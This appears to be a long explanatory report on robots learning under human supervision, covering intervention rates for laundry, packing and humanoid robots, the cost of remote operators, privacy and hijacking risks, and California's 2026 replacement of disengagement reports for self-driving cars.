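TIDE trains the policy while the robot is working, whereas RECAP and ROVE collect a batch of attempts, stop, retrain and start again. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested TIDE on a robot with two industrial arms, while a person watched and took over when necessary. Meanwhile, a computer trained the policy on the new recordings. After every five successful attempts, the computer released an updated policy, which the robot adopted before a later attempt.

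TIDE labels each set of 50 movements by whether a person or the policy made them, and discards sets that contain both. The working robot always runs with the "person" label, so it acts as its teachers do but still benefits from its own recordings. TIDE has no value function, and its only quality filter is to discard every failed attempt.

The four tasks were inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. All methods started from the same policy, and each got 20 attempts per task without human help. The score was the share of the task's steps that the robot completed.

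TIDE scored higher on all four tasks than a policy trained on the same amount of extra demonstrations. But it only matched a policy trained on takeovers in the usual way, after the session ended, completing the whole task just four more times across 80 attempts. TIDE's advantage is speed. Each session took less than an hour on eight H100s, or under 8 processor-hours, compared with an average of 200 for RECAP, though the models and tasks were different.

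TIDE completed 80% of the steps in the screwdriver task, compared with 65% without the labels and 67.5% with only the human movements. Gu and colleagues ran this comparison on one task and did not repeat the training sessions, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

In the same task, a low intervention rate did not mean that the robot was nearly ready to work alone. During training, the person controlled the robot for 3.7% of the time, about 48 seconds over 41 attempts. Without help, the final policy completed 80% of the task's steps. Because the task has only two steps, picking up the bit and inserting it, the policy must have failed to finish at least 4 of its 20 attempts. A second or two of help during insertion adds little to the intervention rate but can decide whether an attempt succeeds.

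The share of time under human control fell during the session, but it covers only successful attempts, leaving out any that failed despite the person's help. Gu and colleagues write that this share measures the burden on the supervisor, not how well the robot performs alone.

### Are demonstrations enough?

Developers disagree about where most of the training data should come from.

Some expect more demonstrations to solve most of the remaining problems, and Generalist is the clearest example. The company, which has 270,000 hours of data, reported that its models improve predictably as the data grows. This is its claim about its own models, and much of the evidence concerns how accurately they predict recorded movements. That accuracy doesn't establish how a robot recovers from its own mistakes, although Ross and Bagnell's bound shows that a low enough error rate makes mistakes rare. Experiments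 with π0.7 provide some independent support. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random 20%. So more data helps, particularly if it differs from what the developer already has.

Other developers rely on practice in the real world. RECAP is their best evidence, because it improved a policy that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. TIDE also supports practice, because the robot learned more from recordings of its own work than from the same amount of new demonstrations. In ROVE, adding demonstrations improved the policy, but it rarely learned to recover from a failure. Physical Intelligence says that a policy that only copies people can't become faster or more reliable than they are. However, a robot has to be fairly good before it starts practicing,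 because one that never closes a box has no successes to learn from. RECAP also explores new approaches only through random variation and human takeovers.

A third group thinks teleoperation can't supply enough data, because the data grows only as fast as a company can hire operators and build robots. Simulation has neither limit. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and the real hand then solved about 60% of ordinary scrambles and 20% of the hardest. But the hand only had to handle one rigid object. π*0.6 was built for tasks that involve cloth, liquids and crumpled cardboard, which are much harder to simulate accurately.

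Human video is cheap and shows real objects. In 2025, the humanoid maker Figure claimed that its robot had learned to navigate cluttered rooms using only video of people. But navigation requires less precision than handling objects, such as folding a shirt. Human video also contains no robot movements for behaviour cloning to copy, so ROVE uses it only to train the value function. π0.7 combines human video with a lot of robot data, so its results can't show that video could replace teleoperation.

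None of these experiments compares the approaches at equal cost. TIDE matched the amount of data, but an hour of demonstrations requires an operator to control the robot the whole time, while an hour of supervised work may need only a minute or two of control and an hour of watching. A fair test would give each approach the same budget for people, robots and computing, then evaluate every robot working without help.

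## Robots at work under human supervision (2025–2026)

Businesses that rent robots also pay, directly or through the rental fee, for the people who step in when the robots need help. Robots now fold laundry, pack orders and load car parts for these businesses, and several makers have published figures on how much help their robots need. Almost all of these figures come from the makers themselves, and each maker counts something different.

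### Laundry and packing

Weave's robots fold clothes for businesses around San Francisco Bay, and remote specialists correct the folds that go wrong. In its account for Physical Intelligence, Weave reports that interventions per full load fell by 50% when the model's early training included Weave's own recordings. Runs of two or more missed grasps fell by 42%. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how much work remains for the specialists. A drop from 16 interventions per load to 8 is 50%, and so is a drop from 4 to 2.

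RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the claim that a Weave robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners worked by itself 92% of the time. Sacra's *Intervention decline drives Weave margins* says a rescue takes 5 to 10 seconds. If both figures described the same robot, and rescues filled the other 8% of its time, it would need 29 to 58 rescues an hour, or about one every minute or two. It would need fewer if the 8% also included time spent waiting for a specialist.

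Ultra's 96.4% figure comes from one filmed shift of order packing, which may not have been typical. RoboHorizon reports a packing speed of 165 items an hour.

Warehouse robots that only pick up goods and put them down do better. Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate from interviews with roboticists that these robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI. One of their examples is Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows items in storage compartments and calls a person when it can't handle an item. For a robot that packs 75 orders an hour, like the imaginary one at the warehouse bench, 99% would mean a failure every 80 minutes and 99.9% one every 13 hours, so the estimate leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how much help the robots need.

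### Figure at BMW and on the parcel line

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of its humanoid robot at a plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. It worked 10-hour shifts Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours.

Figure defined an intervention as a human having to pause or reset the robot. Its goal was zero interventions per shift, but it has not published the rate it achieved. It also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. At three parts a cycle, the totals work out to about 240 cycles per shift, so the robot could fail twice in a shift and still meet the loading target. If a person had to pause it for either failure, the shift would miss the intervention goal.

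BMW also changed the factory for the pilot, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In June 2026 BMW announced another project at the plant, in which the newer Figure 03 will sort jumbled components into carts, as Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* reports. BMW's decision to continue is some evidence that the first robot was worth having, although the company may also be paying to learn.

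InfoCity's *Человекоподобные роботы Figure AI отработали более суток в режиме непрерывной автономности* (2026) reports that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the company's robots, which were sorting parcels in May 2026, had passed 24 hours of continuous autonomous work without a failure. Figure said nobody had controlled them remotely. In a 10-hour contest, three robots working in turn sorted 12,757 parcels and a team of interns sorted 12,926. The interns had 50 minutes of breaks, so if nobody covered for them, they were about 10% faster than the robots while working.

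That is a large gain in speed. Rivière and Denain describe an earlier hour-long demonstration in which Figure's robot was roughly four times slower than an average worker. The evidence on reliability is weaker. By the rule of 3, 24 hours without a failure is compatible with a rate as high as one failure every 8 hours, or about one a shift. Adcock's post also didn't define a failure. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) mentions a 200-hour logistics run with the same model. If that run had no failures, the upper limit would be one every 67 hours.

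### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published a much harder test. Its humanoid tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes around San Francisco Bay where the company had collected no data. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the counts:

| Task | What the robot had to finish | Successes | Same model without pretraining on human behaviour |
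|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 |
| Toys | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 |
| Bed | Place two pillows and both corners of the duvet, and smooth it | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 |

Figure had trained the robot on each chore elsewhere, with other toys, towels and bedding. The robot used one fixed policy per task in all the homes. It had one minute for each toy and three for each towel, and received no partial credit. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. Infobae adds that Figure set the scoring rules beforehand and that the evaluation was blind.

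These are good rules for a company testing its own product, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. The 420 attempts also came from only 30 homes, about 14 per home. A cramped bedroom may have caused several attempts to fail, so results in a new set of homes could differ more than they would if all 420 attempts were independent.

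The 56% can't be compared with Ultra's 96.4%, because when Ultra's robots make a mistake, remote staff correct it and the work continues. If the robot handled each of 14 toys correctly 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would clear the whole room in only about 42% of attempts, close to Figure's result. But a remote operator who dealt with the missed toys would have to help with fewer than one per room on average. A robot that fails in most living rooms without help could therefore be advertised as 94% autonomous.

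Rivière and Denain think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. 1X already takes orders for its NEO home robot at that price, or for $499 a month. According to Market Business News, NEO will ship with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule remote expert supervision for unfamiliar or complicated chores. Scheduled supervision makes the intervention rate harder to interpret, because Steinfeld and colleagues counted only unplanned interactions, so sessions booked every evening would not raise the rate.

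### How many robots can one operator look after?

The packing robot from the warehouse bench needs help 1.5 times an hour, for 40 seconds each time. It therefore takes up one minute of an operator's hour. An operator with n such robots is busy for a share of the time

ρ = n × 1.5 × 40 ÷ 3,600 = n ÷ 60.

Robots sometimes get stuck while the operator is helping another one. In the simplest model of a queue with one server, the average wait before help begins is

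wait = 40 seconds × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ).

The last column assumes the operator costs $30 an hour.

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait | Robots stopped at any moment, on average | Operator cost per robot per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 20 seconds | 0.5 | $1.50 |
| 40 | 67% | 80 seconds | 2 | $0.75 |
| 50 | 83% | 200 seconds | 5 | $0.60 |
| 55 | 92% | 440 seconds | 11 | $0.55 |

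Moving from 20 robots to 50 saves 90 cents per robot per hour, but each robot then spends 10% of its time stopped instead of 2.5%. If an hour of a robot's work is worth more than $12, the lost work costs more than the saving.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate and that robots get stuck independently. It also assumes that the operator takes the oldest request first and never needs a break or time to switch between requests. Rescues vary in length in the model, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every rescue took exactly 40 seconds, the waits would be half as long. The model also treats robots that are already stuck as able to make new requests. Correcting for that reduces the wait to about 17 seconds with 20 robots and 110 seconds with 50.

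The most dangerous assumption is that robots request help independently of one another. A new kind of packaging may reach all the robots on the same morning. If it raises the rate from 1.5 requests an hour per robot to 2, an operator with 20 robots is busy 44% of the time and the average wait rises to 32 seconds. An operator with 50 robots would have 67 minutes of work every hour, and the queue would grow until so many robots stood idle that requests slowed down.

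Robots wait less for help when operators share them. One operator looking after 50 robots is busy 83% of the time, and the average wait is 200 seconds. Two operators sharing 100 robots are each just as busy, but the average wait falls to about 90 seconds, because one can take a request while the other is in the middle of a long rescue. A remote centre that serves many customers can therefore run with less idle staff time than a customer who employs one operator on site.

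#### What a rescue does to the margin

The intervention rate partly determines whether a robot supplier makes money. Weave sells a laundry-folding machine for homes at $7,999, or $450 a month, according to Particle.news' *Weave Launches $7,999 Laundry-Folding Robot for Bay Area Homes*. The machine takes roughly 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, and remote staff briefly step in when needed.

Suppose a household's robot folds one hour-long load of laundry every day, and a person controls it for 8% of that time. That is 2.4 hours of help a month, or $72 at $30 an hour. If the company also pays its operators while they wait, and they are busy a third of the time, the help costs $216 a month, nearly half the subscription. Halving the interventions could save $108 a month per household, provided the company also employed fewer operators per robot.

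Weave's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, depends on how much help each robot needs. Sacra argues that the margin will improve only if rescues fall faster than the number of robots grows, but that condition is stricter than necessary. If Weave had three times as many robots and each needed half as much help, its specialists would have 50% more work, but its revenue would have tripled. Sacra is right that how far rescues fall determines whether Weave becomes a software business or a labour-intensive service.

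NEO's $499 monthly subscription would also cover little operator time. At the same wage, it would pay for less than 17 hours a month, or about half an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot itself.

### What carries over from self-driving cars

Robot developers, like developers of self-driving cars, find that unusual cases take most of the work. Ultra says earlier attempts to automate order packing failed because of a "long tail" of problems caused by variation in workflows, items and packaging. A robot can learn the most common products in a few days and still need help, mainly with products it handles once a month. Its intervention rate then depends heavily on which products the customer sells that week.

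Supervisors of both robots and self-driving cars tire, sometimes for opposite reasons. The driver in Tempe had too little to do. Ultra says better models reduce its remote team's fatigue, which suggests the team had too much to do. With 50 robots, the operator in the queue calculation would get a request every 48 seconds, usually from a different robot with a different problem. An operator who waits for alerts doesn't have to keep watching a machine that rarely fails, but will miss mistakes that don't trigger an alert, such as a wrong item in a parcel.

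Companies have also moved the job of helping robots to remote staff, as they did with robotaxis. But Ultra's remote team and Weave's specialists correct the work themselves, while Waymo's agents advise the car, which does the driving. A company can usually let remote staff correct the work of an arm at a bench because the arm can wait safely, and a short network delay only slows the work.

### What differs

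A packing robot repeats its task about every minute, and a failure usually damages only a parcel or a shirt. The robot would take 64 hours to produce the 96 interventions needed to measure its intervention rate to within 20%. Twenty such robots would take just over three hours, so the developer could repeat the measurement after every software update. At Waymo's 2020 rate of disengagements in California, its cars would have to drive nearly 3 million miles to reach the same count. Because the packing robot's failures do little damage, the developer can also let it work without help and count its failures, without the replays that cars require.

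The customer can often make the robot's surroundings easier to work in, too. Rivière and Denain point out that a factory can be designed around its robots and kept stable, while a home changes constantly. BMW put up partitions, but a city can't do that for robotaxis on every street. This favours factory robots over cars, but it doesn't help robots in homes. A robotaxi company can map its streets and choose not to operate in fog, whereas a home robot has to cope with whatever the household buys, such as a different duvet.

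The main disadvantage robots have compared with cars is a lack of data. People were already driving cars before anyone automated them, so a carmaker can record its customers. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview with Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence, the company explains that the internet has no free data on robot actions, so it has to create its own. The company is comparing robots with language models, which are trained on text and pictures, but the comparison also applies to cars. Tesla's customers add 29 million supervised miles each day, which is nearly a million hours of driving at an average of 30 miles an hour.

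Figure is trying to build a substitute with Index, a dataset of videos of everyday actions that people record with a phone app or a wearable camera. Figure says more than 86,000 people take part each week and add about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. That would be about 50,000 hours a day, or a twentieth of Tesla's total. Comparing hours alone overstates how close Figure is to Tesla, because human video lacks the control movements that a customer's car records. Still, in the trial in 30 homes, first training the model on Index raised its success rate from 8% to 56% with the same task-specific training.

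These differences suggest that robots that work alone will spread unevenly. Conditions are best at a fixed bench, with short tasks, cheap goods and a machine that can pause. Rivière and Denain found nearly this pattern in early 2026, with warehouse picking in commercial use and most household work still in the laboratory. They also found that robots that mainly move around, such as those that deliver food or inspect infrastructure, were ahead of robots that handle objects. Driving may therefore be easier to automate, even though its mistakes are more dangerous.

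### Robots that cannot safely stop

A robot arm bolted to a bench can stop and wait more safely than a two-legged robot, which has to keep balancing and falls if its motors lose power in mid-step. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidy a bedroom together in under two minutes, and the company expects its robots to work in spaces shared with people, where a fall could hurt someone. A two-legged robot therefore needs a controlled way to stop without outside help, such as standing still or lowering itself to the floor.

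Heavy machines can also be dangerous when they stop in the wrong place. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows an unoccupied wheel loader, run by the company Actor in Utah, filling a dump truck. If the loader stopped with a full bucket above the truck's cab, the driver would be in danger until someone moved the bucket. A kitchen robot that freezes may leave oil on a hot burner, and a surgical robot can't safely stop partway through an incision to wait for advice.

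An average wait of 200 seconds for an operator may be acceptable when a robot has a half-packed box, but not when one of these machines has its bucket raised. The operator would have to answer the most dangerous request first, and the company would need enough staff for the worst minute of the day rather than the average one.

Network faults also matter more. Most of the early applications in Physical Intelligence's announcement ran their models in the cloud, so the robot depended on a connection even when no person was helping it. The company reports some had trouble with that connection. A robot that can't safely stop in place therefore needs enough of its control program on board to reach a safe position if the connection drops.

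### Who can see through the robot, and who can move it

A remote operator who helps a robot fold laundry needs to see the laundry, and will usually see part of the room too. The recording may then go to an annotator and into the training data. If the robot's model runs in the cloud, images leave the building even when the robot needs no help. A household that accepts remote help may therefore be letting many people besides the operator see inside its home.

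Pictures from inside homes have already leaked from a much simpler machine. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner took pictures in participants' homes. Some of the pictures went to a labelling company, where contract workers shared several of them in online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The participants had agreed to the recording, but hardly to having the pictures shared this way. The leak came through labelling, so a promise that operators connect only when the robot is stuck would not have prevented it.

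Market Business News says buyers of a home robot need to know when an operator connects, what the robot records and what happens to the recordings. Weave's home robot stays in one place and handles only laundry, so it raises fewer of these questions than NEO, which can walk into a bedroom. A light on the robot and a log of each session would show the owner when someone was watching, but neither would control what happened to the images afterwards.

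A factory robot's cameras may record an unreleased product, a customer's address on a parcel, or how fast each employee works. Employees usually have less choice than homeowners, since their employer agrees to the cameras for them. When Figure introduced the first Helix model, New Atlas asked who would control the data and whether factory robots might reveal trade secrets.

An intruder who takes over the connection can also control the robot. In 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities. They could drive the machines and watch through the cameras, and one shouted racist abuse at a family through the speaker. An intruder could do more with a humanoid that has hands, such as unlock a door or turn on a stove, using the same connection that lets a specialist rescue the robot.

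Researchers at the University of Washington tested this kind of attack in 2015 on a surgical robot that an operator was remotely controlling to move blocks on a test bench. They could delay or change the operator's commands and take control of the robot. They could also make it unusable by repeatedly triggering its emergency stop. Stopping is the natural response to a suspicious command, and it protects people around a packing arm. But if a robot can't stop safely, an attacker could cause harm by triggering that response.

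Privacy also conflicts with training, because developers most want to keep the recordings in which a person had to intervene. Deleting these after each session would protect the household but lose the training data. A company could instead blur faces, crop the picture to the laundry, or keep only footage the owner has approved. Each measure removes something the model might have used, and companies with high intervention rates have the strongest reason to avoid these measures.

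## California replaces the disengagement report (2026)

Robot makers mostly decide for themselves how to count interventions. For self-driving cars, California set the definition in 2014 and dropped it in 2026. The last annual figures came out that February. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), test cars drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025. That was about twice the total in the DMV's release a year earlier, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*.

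Five days after the 2026 release, a campaign group used the new data against Nuro, which makes the driving software for a robotaxi that Uber plans to offer in the San Francisco area. The counts come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026):

| Company and reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
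| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

Consumer Watchdog said that Nuro's cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". Its privacy and technology director, Justin Kloczko, called it frightening that Uber would deploy robotaxis after so little testing "and with such unsuccessful results". The group was also campaigning against an Uber ballot measure that it said would restrict injured people's right to hire lawyers who work for a share of the payout. Its statement includes no reply from Nuro.

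Nuro's decline was too large to be chance. At the 2024 rate, its cars would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, but they had 244. The 646 miles per disengagement is an average, however. If disengagements came at random at that rate, a car would complete about a third of all 700-mile stretches without one.

The figure is also weak evidence about the robotaxi that worried Kloczko, which is a modified Lucid electric SUV. In Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025), a Nuro spokesperson said at the end of October 2025 that people were still driving those cars by hand. Lautier writes in *Uber, Lucid et Nuro vont retirer les opérateurs derrière leurs taxis autonomes* that tests of the self-driving system with a driver at the wheel began in December. The reporting year had ended on 30 November, so most or all of the 244 disengagements must have come from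 other test cars. Those cars' record is still relevant to Nuro's software, but changes in roads, software or instructions to drivers could also have affected the rate.

The DMV had warned in its release that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". In the table, for example, Zoox's figure is three times Waymo's, although Waymo had by far the longer driverless record. Waymo's figure was also a third lower than in 2020, even though it drove most of its 220 million driverless miles after that year. The reports left out Waymo's commercial service because they covered only cars operating under testing permits.

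In May 2026 the DMV gave Nuro permission to test without a driver (Dent, 2026, *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*). By November Nuro's cars were driving with nobody on board in Palo Alto and three neighbouring cities.

### From disengagement to system failure

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that abolished the disengagement report. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

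That describes the old count more broadly than the old rule did, since companies such as Waymo could leave out their routine takeovers.

The replacement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a term the DMV took from SAE International. The dynamic driving task is the moment-by-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. A system failure is a malfunction in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the automated system from reliably sustaining its part of that work. During tests with a safety driver, a company must report such a failure only if the driver takes over in response to it.

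Here is how the two rules treat four takeovers:

| What happens | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| The shift is over and the driver steers into the depot | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A camera fails, the system sounds an alert and the driver takes over | Reportable | Reportable |
| The driver thinks the car is too close to a cyclist and takes over; a replay shows that it would have left enough room | Reportable if the company decides that safety required the takeover | Not reportable |
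| All the equipment works, but the car starts to turn across an oncoming van and the driver brakes | Reportable | Reportable if the misjudgement counts as a malfunction |

The last case matters most. Engineers distinguish between a part that breaks and a system that works as designed but can't handle the situation. The DMV makes this distinction elsewhere in the same rules, listing "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function" as separate subjects. A company could therefore argue that a bad turn by a car in working order isn't a malfunction.

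Some evidence supports a broader reading. The California DMV includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". Its reporting form, the *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, lists nine possible causes, including other road users, weather and construction. The DMV would have little need for these categories if it wanted reports only of broken parts.

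If the driver in Tempe had looked up in time and braked, California's old rule would have required Uber to report a disengagement, because safe operation required the driver to take over. Under the new rule, Uber could report a software issue, or say that the program had followed its design when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, and so had not malfunctioned. Nearly all the contacts in Waymo's replays from Phoenix involved a mistake or violation by another road user, so if companies take "malfunction" to mean broken equipment, their reports could leave out most of the takeovers that prevent crashes.

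The choice of reading would also change the numbers greatly. A company might report 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles, of which 10 came from broken equipment, 15 from misjudgements and 75 from caution. The old measure gives 1,000 miles per disengagement. For the same driving, the new measure gives 10,000 miles per system failure on the narrow reading and 4,000 on the broad one.

#### When the new reports start

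The DMV gave companies 120 days after the rules took effect before the new reports were due. If that period began with the adoption on 28 April, it ended on 26 August 2026. Companies then report system failures every month instead of once a year, with the time, the cause and a location accurate to about 11 metres. They also report their test miles every month, so anyone with both figures can still calculate failures per mile and rank companies by it. As the DMV describes it, the mileage report separates miles by permit type but not by road type, so testing on easy routes will still make a company's rate look better.

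The changeover probably leaves a gap in the data. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so almost nine months of takeovers may appear in neither the old reports nor the new ones. Those months include the first supervised tests of the Lucid robotaxi.

### Fifty thousand miles and a safety case

Under the new rules, a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California had previously banned heavy vehicles from testing. Truck developers can drive up to 400,000 of the miles at each stage in other states, on comparable roads and in comparable conditions. Vehicles with a top speed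 of 25 miles an hour need only 10,000 miles.

For a car, 50,000 miles is not much. A fleet of 100 cars, about the number Lautier gives for the Lucid robotaxis, would need to drive only 500 miles each. The distance is useful mainly for finding common faults:

| How often a fault shows up | Chance of seeing it within 50,000 miles | Within 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 5,000 miles | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
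| Once per 50,000 miles | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Once per 500,000 miles | 10% | 63% |
| Once per 5 million miles | 1% | 10% |

Even 50,000 miles without a crash would be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of 3, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one crash every 17,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often as the average American driver would still have about a 39% chance of completing the distance without a reported crash. A company can also meet the minimum regardless of how many disengagements occur over those miles. At Nuro's 2025 rate, there would be about 77.

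The safety case therefore has to cover the rare faults. The company must describe its evidence on functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity, and operational safety. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. California's requirements go further than federal practice. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, NHTSA has for years invited companies to submit safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary and NHTSA does not approve them.

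The DMV will decide how demanding the safety case is. Before granting a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury, a term the rules don't define, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV also softened its first draft at the industry's request. Companies submit a description of the safety case and its evidence rather than all the evidence, and they no longer have to send a revised version within ten working days of each important change. The DMV explained that the full evidence can be highly technical and very long. But a description written by the applicant makes it harder for a reviewer to find a weak simulation or a missing test.

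A company applying to deploy a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, no longer has to include supervised takeovers in its final application. The California DMV asks for its miles, crash reports, hard-braking events and immobilisations, but only applicants with Level 3 systems have to report system failures during supervised tests. The department can still consult the monthly reports it will already have. Waymo's own readiness criteria don't include an intervention rate either.

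After a company has its permit, some changes to where or how its vehicles operate require 25,000 more miles of testing for a light vehicle and 250,000 for a heavy one.

### Cars that stop and cars that brake

A disengagement report can't cover what happens in an empty car, because nobody is on board to disengage the system. California now requires companies to report when a driverless car becomes immobilised. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled and blocked intersections, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

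Each report gives the time, the place, the vehicle's identification number and the road's speed limit. It also records any manual intervention, meaning that a person drove the car away or, if the car has no controls, that a remote driver helped. Advice from a remote assistant doesn't count as manual intervention. The new reports don't cover requests for assistance either, so California's rules still don't require the figure that seven companies refused to give Senator Markey. The DMV had also proposed that companies state in their permit applications how quickly they could retrieve a stopped car and how many people would do it, but it dropped this after companies objected that the answers change with circumstances.

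During testing, with or without a driver, companies must also report hard braking. An event counts if the car

- brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second,
- loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour) of speed, and
- is on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more.

Braking at 5 metres per second squared is roughly half the acceleration of gravity, enough to stop a car travelling at 35 miles an hour in about 24 metres. Half a second at that rate slows the car by only 2.5 metres per second, so it has to brake for slightly longer, or harder, to meet the second condition. The report also includes the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance, and how fast the car was closing on it.

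These details help separate a necessary stop from a false alarm, but the DMV dropped a requirement to explain what caused each event. Stopping for a child and stopping for a plastic bag can produce similar speed readings. The DMV raised its threshold partly because it feared the public would mistake sensible braking for bad driving.

A low count can also be a bad sign. In Tempe, Uber's car did not brake hard before it hit Herzberg, so its trip would have added no braking events to the count before the crash. Regulators therefore need crash reports as well as braking data, and California now uses the ones companies already send to NHTSA.

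### Who decides which takeovers count?

Companies had argued that drivers often disengage the system for discretionary or routine reasons, and that disengagements were the least directly connected to safety of the measures the DMV was considering. The DMV agreed, and wrote that the new data would reflect performance rather than "conservative safety practices". This is a good argument, because the old figure made a company look worse if its drivers took over early.

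The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association praised the finished rules as "a clear, workable path to test and deploy", according to CBS News. State Senator Dave Cortese, who calls the cars "unfinished technology", thought the rules might not change much for companies such as Waymo in the short term. He has introduced a bill that would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. The Teamsters union in California promised legal action against the rules.

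Under the new definition, the company still makes a judgement, but it now decides whether the system malfunctioned rather than whether safety required a takeover. This is an improvement when equipment breaks, because the car's logs will usually show that a sensor or computer failed. But when the system misjudges a situation, the company can now leave a dangerous takeover out of its report on the grounds that the system didn't malfunction. The DMV can ask for more information about any incident, but only if it knows the incident happened.

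A similar problem affects crash reports. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that the federal order requires a manufacturer to report only crashes it has "notice" of, so it can avoid reporting by not collecting data from its vehicles. California's crash reports follow the same order. The problem is smaller for a robotaxi company, which monitors its own fleet, than for a company that sells cars to the public.

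The repeal also ends an imperfect public record that outsiders used. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), for example, analysed the disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 to look for the limits of automated vehicles. The new reports could serve such research better because they include exact times and places. Outsiders are less likely to see the safety cases, since companies can claim trade secret protection.

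### Waymo loses the freeways

The rules faced an early test in November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The agency called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press).

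Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped commercial freeway rides in its other cities but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures that followed similar incidents in May. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because its software sometimes failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

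This problem might not have appeared in most of the new data. The cars had no safety driver, so there was no takeover to report. They hit nothing, and a car that keeps driving through a construction zone isn't immobilised. The braking reports cover only testing, not commercial service.

Of the new reports, only the police notice clearly fits. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Before that, they could cite only a human driver, so a Waymo that made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno got no ticket (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). The company must forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. Officers can send notices only for violations they learn of, so the number of notices depends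 on where the police are.

The DMV's response was narrower than its suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. The 2026 rules let it restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions, so it could bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its city service.

### Britain, the United Nations and other robots

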